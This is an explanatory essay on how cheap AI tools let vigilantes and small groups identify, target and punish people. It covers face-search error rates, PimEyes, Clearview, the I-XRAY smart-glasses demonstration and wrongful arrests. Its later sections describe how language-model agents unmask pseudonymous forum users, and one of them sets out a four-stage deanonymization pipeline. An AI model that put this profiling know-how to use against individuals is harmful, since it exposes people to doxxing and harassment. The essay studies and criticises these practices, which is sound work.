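# How cheap AI tools spread coercive power to small groups

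## The powers to identify, target and punish

Suppose a phone video shows an unidentified man hitting a child in a park. A British police force can compare a still from the video with the photographs that officers take of people on arrest. A trained operator reviews the possible matches, an investigator weighs the operator's choice against the other evidence, and a court decides whether anyone goes to prison. A volunteer with a laptop, the same still, a search engine and perhaps a few thousand followers can publish a name without anyone's permission, and the name may be wrong. The philosopher Chris MacDonald (2026), in *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, recounts a similar case from Bethesda, Maryland. In 2020, Twitter users had a blurry photograph of a cyclist who had hit children and rammed adults in a local park. They identified the wrong man and threatened him online, and the police sent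 patrol cars to his neighbourhood because they thought he might be in danger.

AI has since made the volunteer's laptop much more useful. Facial recognition programs, chatbots, language-model agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user), hacking tools and guided drones all cost far less than the staff and equipment that once did the same work. It is unclear whether such tools give individuals, volunteer networks and vigilantes the powers that states used to hold almost alone and, if so, whether that checks central power or adds to it. It could do both, since a crowd that exposes an official one year may do a government's work for it the next.

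Coercive capability is the practical ability to make people act, or stop acting, by threatening or inflicting harm. It has three steps. Identification attaches a real name to a face, an account or an act. Targeting means choosing a person to harm and finding where or how to reach them. Punishment means harming or penalizing a person for something they did, or that others believe they did. A group may be able to carry out one step but not another. Police may have a name and an address but no legal ground to act on them, and a crowd may be furious with someone it cannot identify. Doxxing, which means publishing someone's identity or personal details without consent, usually to expose them to pressure, covers the first two steps and leaves the punishment to people who read the post. Coercion can also work without punishment, if people stay at home or keep quiet because they expect to be exposed.

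### What the state claims

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account of who may use these powers. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state by its characteristic means, because states have pursued too many different ends to be defined by them. A community is a state if it successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. Other institutions and individuals may use force only as far as the state permits, as when a householder fights off a burglar. Weber contrasted this with earlier times, when kin groups and many other bodies used force as a matter of course.

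In Weber's definition, the state successfully claims a monopoly only on legitimate physical force. Robbery does not refute this, because robbers do not successfully claim a right to rob. No state has needed a monopoly on shaming people or writing to their employers, and crowds do a great deal of both. The definition also does not reserve identifying or targeting people to the state. Governments came to hold most of the means for doing so because registries, laboratories and detectives are expensive. Cheap tools therefore affect that advantage first, and the monopoly on force only later, if at all.

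Weber used "legitimate" to describe what people accept as rightful, whether from custom, a leader's charisma or belief in valid rules. States under the rule of law add procedures to that acceptance. Police need probable cause, and often a warrant, before they search or arrest. The accused can learn the charges, have a lawyer and challenge witnesses, and the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. A convicted person can appeal, and many countries pay compensation for wrongful convictions. MacDonald argues that much of this procedure helps courts reach the truth, so that they convict fewer innocent people and let fewer guilty people go free. Vigilantes mostly act without these safeguards. Even a vigilante who has the right person may not know whether the act was murder or manslaughter. The penalties vigilantes choose are also blunt, and MacDonald notes that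 online crowds almost always demand that the person lose their job.

British police are subject to many rules on face recognition. *Police use of facial recognition*, a government factsheet, lists data protection, human rights, equality and police evidence laws that forces must follow when they scan crowds in real time. Practice looks weaker in searches after the event. The police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of reporting in the Guardian. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted wrongly. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities by mistake. The data protection regulator judged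 that compliance "remains inconsistent overall", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

These failures matter, and any comparison with vigilantes should take the police as they are. Still, inspectors could find the failures because forces keep records and answer to somebody. In the same month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog. MacDonald notes in a footnote that police and courts also fall short, but that correction is at least possible in their case. MacDonald argues for a presumption against vigilantism, which can give way where the police are absent or corrupt enough.

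### Vigilantes before AI

The most widely cited definition of vigilantism comes from the criminologist Les Johnston, whose *What Is Vigilantism?* (1996) lists six necessary features. Participants plan it in advance. They are private citizens who take part voluntarily. It is a form of "autonomous citizenship", and so a social movement. It uses or threatens force. It arises when somebody breaks, or seems about to break, the norms of an established order. It aims to control crime or other infractions by offering security to the participants and to others. The definition does not require vigilantes to break the law or to punish anyone.

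Critics have disputed several of these points. MacDonald thinks that the idea of a social movement fits the frontier posse better than most modern cases, and that vigilantes nearly always do break the law. He also finds it unclear why force should be essential, since economic harm can hurt as much as a beating. The political scientist Regina Bateson leaves force out of her definition, "the extralegal prevention, investigation, or punishment of offenses". MacDonald objects that this would include someone who keeps a log of a neighbour's parking violations. Because Bateson includes investigation, a volunteer who works out who a suspect is, tells the police and stops there may already be a vigilante, whereas MacDonald treats that volunteer as a borderline case. A narrower definition is more useful for questions of coercion. In this sense, digital vigilantism is punishment that private people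 organise online without legal authority. This excludes volunteers who only establish facts, though others may use those facts to punish.

Trottier (2016), in *Digital Vigilantism as Weaponisation of Visibility*, gives the fullest account of how online vigilantism differs from the older form. People take collective offence at something another person did, from bad parking to terrorism, and retaliate together through phones and social platforms. Their main weapon is unwanted, intense and lasting visibility. Years later, the campaign may still be the top search result for the target's name. Trottier finds that each of Johnston's features of vigilantism changes online. Coordination becomes so easy that little planning is needed. The line between private people and the state blurs, because a police appeal for information can set off a campaign, as happened in the Netherlands after footage of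 a group attack on a youth was made public. Exposure replaces direct force, though threats and visits to the target's home may follow. Trottier worries about accurate details as well as misidentification, since correct addresses make the harassment possible.

Groups could do all of this before AI, as the Chinese practice known as "human flesh search" shows. The phrase dates from 2001, when users of a forum on Mop.com answered one another's trivia questions. It soon came to mean a search for people, by people, with the results posted in public. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Crowd-Powered Search Groups*, identified 487 such episodes between 2001 and November 2010. Many of the old discussions had vanished, so they analysed 98 episodes whose threads survived and whose participants had replied to one another. These contained 904,823 posts from 397,583 users. Almost 95 percent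 of the users had only answered the opening post, which kept the thread at the top of the forum but did not help the search. The other 20,813, roughly two hundred per episode, worked with each other's information. AI tools can take over work from these searchers, but they do not replace the much larger audience, which does most of the punishing.

The first case to draw wide press coverage came in 2006, when a video showed a woman crushing a kitten to death with her heel. Time's *Cat Killer Hounded into Exile* (2013) says thousands of users pieced together clues from the footage, including a credit that led to a company in Hangzhou. The China Story's *Human Flesh Search Engine* says acquaintances apparently recognised her within six days. Both accounts say she lost her job, but they differ on what the crowd contributed. If acquaintances named her, the crowd helped by getting her picture to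 someone who already knew her.

Other searches went wrong, or punished people for things that no court would punish. Wang Fei, a Beijing advertising employee whose wife killed herself after learning of his affair, lost his job and received hundreds of calls after her diary appeared online. Wang later sued and won damages. Yin Feng, a part-time taxi driver in Urumqi, had a number plate that partly matched the plate of a driver who had spat on a homeless person. In a BBC report that MCLC reposted as *internet vigilantes*, Yin insisted that the crowd had the wrong man and said he had received thousands of angry calls.

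Online searches of this kind sometimes checked the state, within limits that the state set. In August 2012 internet users noticed a safety official from Shaanxi province, Yang Dacai, grinning at the site of a bus crash that had killed thirty-six people. They then found photographs of him wearing watches he could not have afforded on an official's salary. The government sacked Yang, and a court sentenced him to fourteen years for corruption. *Hunting corrupt officials online*, an academic study of such searches, treats the exposure and removal of officials as a political use of the internet that worries about privacy had obscured. In Yang's case, though, the state carried out the punishment. According to The China Story, the government seems to tolerate searches aimed at lower-level local officials, who serve as "punching bags" for public frustration.

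The practice could also serve the central authorities directly. In 2008, after riots in Lhasa, the Party used propaganda to stir up anger at people it considered unpatriotic over Tibet. Grace Wang, a Chinese student at Duke University in North Carolina, tried to mediate between two groups of demonstrators there. Searchers published her parents' address in Qingdao, somebody smeared faeces on their door, and her parents went into hiding. Wang received death threats serious enough to involve the FBI.

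### What it means for a power to spread

People who say that AI "diffuses" coercive power may mean that a task now costs less for those who could already do it, that people without skill can now do it, or that a group has gained power relative to the state. In the third case, the group can do what the state once prevented or resist what the state once imposed. People often cite lower costs to argue that groups have gained relative power, but lower costs alone do not show this.

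In China, human flesh search has given way to *kaihe*, or "unboxing", in which people get hold of private data by technical means and post it so that others will target the victim. Nobody reports any use of AI in this case. In March 2025, according to China Daily, a 13-year-old girl and others used the method against a pregnant woman who had made an inoffensive remark about a South Korean celebrity. Caixin Global's *Cyberbullying in Fandom Circles* (2025) compares unboxing with the forum searches of earlier years. The comparison shows that far less skill was needed, since a child could now do what had once occupied thousands of forum users. Unboxing gave people power over private individuals, but the state lost none of its own. Regulators ordered platforms to take down unboxing tutorials and to open fast channels for complaints. Global Times' *China's top procuratorate highlights doxxing,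 celebrity data leaks* (2026) describes the prosecution of several people who had gathered more than 16 million items of personal data and harassed 47 victims, five of them minors. They received prison terms ranging from nine months to four years and five months.

A tool that makes it faster to identify people need not shift the balance between small groups and the police. In a hypothetical case, naming one person takes 100 hours of work, a volunteer network has 1,000 hours a month, and a police force has 100,000. The network can name 10 people a month and the police 1,000. If a tool cuts the work to one hour for both, the network can name 1,000 and the police 100,000, which is still a hundred times as many. The police also have arrest photographs and the authority to detain people, which the tool does not give to others.

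A tool that identifies people shifts the balance of power between two sides when identification was the scarce step for only one of them. A network with thousands of members ready to phone a target's employer, but no name to give them, gains a great deal from such a tool, while a police force that already has more names than its detectives can pursue gains little. The tool may be most useful to a government that has plenty of officers but cannot identify the people at a protest. Judging its effect in a given case therefore requires knowing which step was holding each side back.

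Another measure, the offense-defense balance, compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of preventing or surviving the attack. Scholars of war developed the idea for armies. A tool shifts the balance toward offense when it cuts the attacker's costs by more than the defender's, whether the attacker is a volunteer or a government.

### How often the name is right

The usefulness of a fast identification depends on its accuracy, which three quantities describe. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom a search identifies. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined. For a face search, this means how often the right person is in the collection.

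Suppose a volunteer runs 1,000 searches, each on a picture of a different stranger. In 100 of them, the collection contains another picture of the right person, so the base rate is 10 percent. The software finds 90 of those 100, a recall of 90 percent. In the other 900 searches it should return nothing, but in 5 percent of them, or 45, it returns somebody who looks similar. The volunteer now has 135 names, of which 90 are correct, so precision is two thirds and 45 people have been wrongly identified.

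If the same software runs 1,000 searches of a collection that contains the right person half the time, it finds 450 of the 500 who are there and offers a lookalike in 25 of the other 500 searches. Precision rises to about 95 percent. An accuracy figure therefore means little to someone who does not know who is in the collection, and volunteers seldom know.

What happens to the 45 wrongly matched people depends on who has their names. A careful investigator who knows that a match is only a lead checks where each person was that day and rules most of them out. An online crowd starts punishing people as soon as it has their names. Crowds have accused the wrong people without face search software, most notoriously after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Cheaper searches make the problem worse. If a lower price leads volunteers to run 10,000 searches instead of 1,000, precision stays at two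 thirds, but the number of wrongly accused people rises from 45 to 450.

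## Face search open to anyone

In the earlier example, the volunteer runs 1,000 searches, and the software offers a lookalike in 5 percent of those where the right person is not in its collection. A real service may do much better or much worse, depending on how many faces it has collected, how close a resemblance it counts as a match, and how good the volunteer's photograph is.

### How a search works

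Face search compares one photograph with a large collection to find other pictures of the same person. The software first finds the face in the photograph, crops it and straightens it. A neural network then turns the crop into a list of numbers, often 512, called a template. Developers train the network on millions of labelled photographs until it gives similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. The service has already computed a template for every face in its collection, so a search only has to measure how close the new template is to each stored one. Cosine similarity, a common score, is 1 when two templates point in exactly the same direction and near 0 for unrelated faces. The software lists the faces that score above a threshold the operator chooses, closest first.

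Some services and police systems set no effective threshold for a match and show the closest faces however low their scores. If the person in the photograph is not in the collection, the search still returns a list of candidates, all of them wrong.

When a face search returns every face above a similarity threshold, the expected number of wrong candidates is roughly the size of the collection multiplied by the false match rate, which is how often the software wrongly matches two different people. If a service holds one billion faces and its software makes one false match in every 100 million comparisons, each search returns about ten wrong faces. If the right person is in the collection and the software finds them, they are one of about eleven candidates. Otherwise, all the candidates are wrong. The same software would return a wrong face in only about one search in nine against a police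 collection of 12 million, and almost never against a list of 1,000 police officers.

The best software does better than this. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, one of the standard tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) searched mugshots of 12 million people. They set the threshold so that only one search in 400 produced a false match when the right person was absent, or about one false match in 5 billion comparisons. At that rate, a billion-face collection would still produce a wrong face in roughly one search in five. Stricter thresholds make the software miss more of the people who are in the collection. When only one search in 1,000 was allowed a false match, the two best algorithms missed between 3 and 5 percent of them, and nearly all the others missed more than 8 percent.

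These calculations wrongly treat all strangers as equally likely to match. The software often falsely matches twins and siblings, and the number of people of the searched person's own sex and ethnic group matters more than the total.

A person who checks the results by eye catches some of the errors, but a bigger collection makes that harder too. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, removed the right man from a collection of police booking photographs and measured how closely the best remaining face resembled him. The average similarity was 0.18 with 500 images and 0.41 with about 24,000. They then asked 104 students to learn a man's face and look for him among six photographs, one of which was the software's best lookalike. The students picked the lookalike 8 percent of the time when it came from the small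 collection and 20 percent when it came from the large one. The exact percentages may not carry over to real cases, because the experiment used only eight suspects and sorting photographs in a laboratory is not like witnessing a crime. But the collections that police and the public search are thousands of times larger, so their lookalikes should be closer still.

### Covered and blurred faces

On good portraits, the best algorithms in the 2021 NIST tests missed the right person only about 0.1 percent of the time among 12 million people. On photographs from self-service kiosks, where the face often ran off the edge of the picture or tilted sharply down, the error rate was often above 20 percent. Vendors have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier that took first place in most of NIST's August 2026 scenarios, reported more than 40 percent fewer errors on border photographs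 than its 2025 entry made. The gap between posed and unposed pictures has persisted, though. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* summarises NIST data in which 233 of 503 algorithms exceeded 99 percent accuracy at matching a carefully posed photograph to a visa photograph, but none did at matching an unposed picture to a kiosk photograph.

A mask in the new photograph mainly makes the software miss people it should recognize. Slides from NIST (2020) show one algorithm's failure rate rising from 0.4 to 2.4 percent, and another's from 1 to 43 percent. Both algorithms predate the pandemic, and developers have since adapted their products to masks. If the stored face is covered too, the software also mistakes strangers for each other more often, and NIST found false match rates 10 to 100 times higher than with an uncovered stored face. If every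 stored face in the billion-face example were covered, the ten wrong candidates would become 100 to 1,000.

Blur works in a similar way. For *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) reduced good photographs until only about five pixels separated the eyes, a plausible resolution for a distant security camera. With a threshold chosen on clear pictures, the software recognised fewer than 2 percent of the people who were in the collection. It rarely made false matches, because almost nobody scored above the threshold. An operator who wants results from such a picture has to lower or ignore the threshold, which brings the false matches back. Earlier studies cited in the paper found a false match in more than 20 percent of searches when the new or stored pictures were poor.

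Pangelinan and colleagues propose a check that needs no threshold. They run the same photograph through ten separately trained networks and trust the top result only if all ten agree. When the person was in the collection and all ten agreed, the match was correct at least 97 percent of the time, even with the worst pictures. But with clear photographs of people who were absent from a collection of about 13,000, all ten networks agreed on the same wrong person in roughly 6 percent of searches. An ordinary user of a public service sees only one network's list and cannot make this check.

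### PimEyes, Clearview and home-made systems

PimEyes is the best-known service that lets anyone search for a face. Its software continuously scans the public web for faces and has collected billions of images, according to PPC Land's *noyb sues Hamburg DPA as PimEyes keeps scanning faces unhindered*. A visitor uploads a photograph and gets back other pictures that the software has matched to that face. These come from places such as blogs and news sites, not social media, according to Biometric Update's *Complaint filed against PimEyes in UK* (2022). The page where a picture appears often gives the person's name, in a staff list or a caption, so PimEyes does not need to. The service therefore exposes people whose employers or local newspapers publish captioned photographs, and may miss everybody else. A search for someone with no pictures online cannot find that person, but it can return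 a lookalike.

Clearview AI, an American company, built a larger collection by scraping social media as well, and it sells access mainly to police. Argueta and colleagues report that the largest collections used by police hold more than 70 billion images. At one false match in 5 billion comparisons, a search of that many images would return about 14 wrong pictures, though several might show the same stranger. A trained operator with Clearview and an amateur with PimEyes therefore face much the same problem of telling a match from a lookalike, but the operator has a duty to check other records, such as addresses and vehicle data, while the amateur usually has only the open web.

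Private individuals have also built their own systems. In 2020 Christopher Howell, a self-taught programmer in Portland, Oregon, trained one on news photographs, social media pictures and a public database of police officers. It recognised only about 20 percent of the city's police, according to *Face Recognition Face-Off*, a digest of New York Times reporting. But when the person in a picture is known to be a Portland officer, the system only needs to search photographs of Portland officers, so it has far fewer people to confuse with the right one than a search of the whole web would. Howell used the system to identify at least one officer and did not plan to release it. A Belarusian researcher, Andrew Maximov, built another that compared the visible features of masked officers with photographs on social media. NIST's tests show why searching a large collection for a masked face works poorly.

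### From the phone to the glasses

In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that software could do nearly all the work of a face search. Their project, I-XRAY, streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer, which picked out faces and submitted them to PimEyes. A language model read the resulting web pages and extracted a likely name and occupation. The program then looked up the name on people-search sites, which sell home addresses and phone numbers, and sent the results to the wearer's phone. The students tried it on classmates and on strangers in the Boston subway, whom they greeted as if they had met before. They did not release the code.

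I-XRAY combined existing parts that anyone could already buy. The glasses made the camera inconspicuous, PimEyes did the identification, and the language model read the results. That reading used to take a person several minutes per face, which had limited how many strangers anyone would bother to look up. The result also included an address, so a single search went from identification to targeting. I-XRAY was a demonstration rather than a test, so it gives no error rate. A person who reads ten candidate pages may notice that two of them cannot describe the same man, but someone who receives a single name on a phone does not see the other candidates.

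Meta, which makes the glasses, has since worked on its own face recognition. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned a feature, internally called "Name Tag", that would let wearers identify people and ask Meta's AI assistant about them (MacRumors, *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, 2026). An internal memo proposed launching it in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy groups would be busy with other things (Biometric Update, *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state enforcers to block the plan.

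In June, WIRED found inactive code for the feature in the glasses' companion app, which had been installed on more than 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day later, and a spokesman called the work exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). The code would have compared the faces in view with a database stored on the wearer's phone, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*. Because that database is small, the system would recognise acquaintances reliably, but it could not name a stranger unless Meta supplied more faces. That makes it much less useful to a vigilante than I-XRAY. But I-XRAY needed nothing from Meta except the camera in its glasses, which now start at $299, according to Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*.

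### When police believe the match

A wrong face match can do harm even when police run the search with training, written rules and other evidence. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The following summer a judge signed a warrant for Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. Dillon sued in June 2026, and his account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for him in July. The case is pending, and these are allegations.

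An officer used a phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned to one side. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through a face search, and the lead investigator noted that they "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. That score measures how similar two face templates are, not the probability that they show the same man. The Florida system that the sheriff's office uses held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so it was likely to contain a close lookalike whether or not it contained the real suspect.

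Police then showed six pictures, including Dillon's, to the restaurant manager, who had been busy during the incident. She was "100% percent sure" it was him. The lineup could add little evidence, because the software had already picked Dillon for looking like the man on the video, while the other five only had to look like Dillon. More than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests after police face searches in the United States involved a lineup of this kind, according to the complaint. The error rate is unknown, because the 15 are only the cases that became public and nobody knows how many searches police run or how many mistakes went unnoticed.

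Other evidence pointed away from Dillon. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but licence-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. Dillon had also told the investigator by phone about a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The warrant application mentioned none of this. Deputies arrested him at home in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck for bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. Dillon told CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, that he now avoids speaking to children in public. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, whom Dillon is also suing, has said that if an officer brought him a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office", according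 to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

Another Jacksonville case cost a 38-year-old father, whom reporters call Nick, $45,000, and a court ordered him separated from his daughter, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but the police report was not removed. The deputy who arrested him is not on prosecutors' list of officers they regard as unreliable, according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026). A third man, from North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail on a car-theft charge and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the case, according to the complaint and the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

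Dillon has remedies, though they came late. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and he can sue the city and the officers for damages and policy changes. His lawyers can reconstruct the case almost hour by hour because the police kept the notes, the plate-reader query and the warrant application, which are now evidence against them.

A person whom a private user misidentifies has far fewer ways to contest the mistake than a person whom police misidentify. The first sign may be a stranger's phone call to an employer, and there is no charge to answer or search result to inspect. In the United States the victim can sue whoever published the false accusation for defamation, if they can find that person and the person has money. Federal law largely shields the platform that carried the post. The face search service is a difficult target for a lawsuit because it accused nobody, and it may be abroad.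 Nobody can drop an online accusation as prosecutors drop charges, and even a complete correction may reach only some of the people who saw the original. Unlike police, a private user cannot jail the victim, and that is a major difference. But many of Dillon's losses came from outside jail. His mugshot stayed online after prosecutors dropped the charges, and people in his community still ask him about the case.

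### How far the law reaches

Most American rules on face search restrict the police. At least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and the state of Vermont, have banned police face search, according to Dillon's complaint. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids a lineup after a face match unless other evidence also points to the suspect. Argueta and colleagues think such a rule might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. These laws do not cover private searches, so a Boston resident can still run a photograph through PimEyes. Boston's ban does not apply to federal agents either, and immigration officers have their own face search app, Mobile Fortify.

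Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. Violators can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban targets those who build such databases and does not clearly cover people who only search them.

Several European regulators had already reached the same view under older data-protection law, and their experience suggests how the ban may fare. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that Italy and Greece each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. Three years later, Clearview had not paid the Italian fine and still had the Italian data on its servers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK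 and US*. Austria's regulator found a breach in 2023 but told the company to delete only one complainant's data. The Austrian privacy group noyb has since filed a criminal complaint, which could make the company's managers personally liable.

PimEyes has been even harder to regulate. Hamburg's data protection authority received a complaint about it in July 2020. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority considers the service illegal but will not take effective action because the company seems to be in Dubai. After the authority closed the case, noyb sued it in April 2026 with the support of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. PimEyes has told US Senator Marsha Blackburn that the authorities who examined it "identified no violations", a claim her office quoted back to the company as beside the point.

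The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has had more effect, because people can sue under it themselves. A private company must inform people in writing and obtain their written release before it collects a scan of their face. A court can award $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Clearview has offices and customers in the United States and could not ignore the suits. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, it agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses nationwide, but it kept its police customers outside Illinois. A separate class action ended in 2025 after five years, when a settlement gave the claimants a stake in the company instead of cash.

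The law therefore cut off private buyers from one of the most powerful face searches but let police keep using it, while an offshore rival stayed open to the public. The Illinois statute also covers individuals, so in principle a resident could sue a stranger who scanned their face without consent. But the resident would first have to learn about the scan, and PimEyes does not notify the person in the photograph.

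## Linking anonymous accounts to real names

People who keep their photographs off the web may still have written thousands of comments under a pseudonym. Each comment can reveal a detail, such as a city, a trade or a complaint about a particular hospital. A patient reader could often combine these details to identify the writer. This took hours, and hardly any account was worth the effort, so few users had much to fear.

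### Protection by cost

Information that anyone may look at stays private in effect when finding and compiling it takes a lot of work. American lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have treated the difficulty as a form of privacy in its own right. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to drop a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, because a search engine can invade privacy by gathering facts that are each public.

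Computer scientists had already shown that little besides cost protected anonymity. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix released without names for a public contest, the Netflix Prize. They matched the anonymous records with ratings that people had posted on IMDb. Their program often needed only a few films to find a match. It gave more weight to a shared rating of an obscure film than to one of a blockbuster, allowed small differences in score and date, and accepted a match only if the best candidate scored well above the runner-up.

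*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026) tested whether the attack still needs an expert. The attacker knew a few of one user's ratings, with some scores and dates slightly wrong, and had to find that user's record among 1,000. With only two ratings, the hand-built matching formula succeeded 56 to 60 percent of the time. An agent running GPT-5 on plain instructions succeeded 79 percent of the time, and one running Claude 4.5 succeeded 53 percent of the time. With eight ratings, all three succeeded more than 97 percent of the time. The agents' main advantage was that nobody had to design a matching formula for them.

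The Netflix data was already organized by film, score and date, but someone had to read forum comments and extract facts from them before a program could match them. Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can do this work, inferring a writer's location, occupation or income from ordinary posts. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writer who complains about waiting to make a hook turn, mentions the price of a 34D bra and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these details a model can infer that the writer is a woman aged 45 to 50 living in Melbourne, a city known for hook turns. This profile reduces the number of people the writer could be, but it doesn't include a name.

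### From a profile to a name

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues automated the whole task in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. To avoid unmasking anonymous users and to be able to check the answers, they studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised what each person had written, removing the person's name, handles, personal websites and anything else that a web search would trace straight back to them. It left in employers, universities, interests and the names of colleagues. The researchers then gave the summary to an agent with web search and asked it who the person was.

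The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right, and it gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

Results depended heavily on what people wrote about. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the agent identified 13 and named the wrong person for five. Among 36 Reddit users who had asked for advice on their résumés, it identified nine and named the wrong person for one. The researchers suspect that many in the second group discussed software jobs in terms that would fit thousands of people.

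One test involved people whose identities the researchers did not know. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, had already identified six scientists from 24 of these interviews by matching descriptions of projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues selected 33 interviews because the scientists discussed past research in them, and their agent named 11 people. The researchers rejected two names that conflicted with the transcripts and judged the other nine correct, but nobody has published a list of participants to check them against. The nine are 27 percent of the selected interviews and 7 percent of all 125.

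### The four stages

An agent on the open web is hard to study because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches accounts within a fixed collection, as the Netflix attack did. They describe its four stages but have not released the code or the data.

In the extract stage, a language model reads a person's posts, ignores the generic ones and writes a short summary of lasting traits, such as where the person lives, what they do and their serious hobbies. In the search stage, software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as face search converts a face into a template, and retrieves the closest candidates. A language model then reasons about these 15 to 100 people and picks the most likely match, and in some tests a stronger model checks the choice. To calibrate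 the results, the system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker ignores matches below a chosen threshold. As in face search, a stricter threshold gives fewer names and fewer mistakes.

The main test started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users, which is the direction a stalker might need. Two further tests split Reddit users' histories in two, and the system had to match the halves. One separated film fans' comments in a large general forum from their comments in several smaller ones, and the other split each user's history into two periods at least a year apart. The table gives recall at two levels of precision.

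| Test | Candidates | Netflix-style method, 99% precision | Language models, 99% precision | Language models, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit history split by date | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

Most of the improvement in the LinkedIn test came from the reasoning stage. Search alone found 4.4 percent of people at 99 percent precision, and adding reasoning raised that to 45.1 percent. The 45.1 percent figure is uncertain, because the paper's analysis by pool size gives 33 percent for the same precision and number of candidates. Even 33 percent is hundreds of times the share the older method found on unstructured text.

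The film test shows that people become easier to identify as they post more. Its summaries contained only opinions about films. At 90 percent precision, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

Real platforms have many more users than these tests included. In the test split by date, recall fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of candidates grew tenfold. Lermen and colleagues extended that trend from 10,000 candidates to a million and estimated about 35 percent recall at 90 percent precision. The extrapolation, which they call coarse, assumes the trend holds up to a hundred times the largest number of candidates they tested.

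### Accounts with no match

In the experiments described so far, every account belonged to somebody the system could find. Real collections also contain accounts whose owners have left no trace under their own names. This raises the same base-rate problem as searching a set of photos for the face of somebody who is not in it.

Let π be the share of accounts that have a match. For those accounts, T is the rate at which the attacker names the right person and F the rate at which the attacker names a wrong one. For accounts without a match, A is the rate at which the attacker names anybody. The right names are then πT of all accounts. The wrong ones are πF from accounts with a match and (1−π)A from accounts without one. Precision is the right names divided by all the names:

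precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1−π)A)

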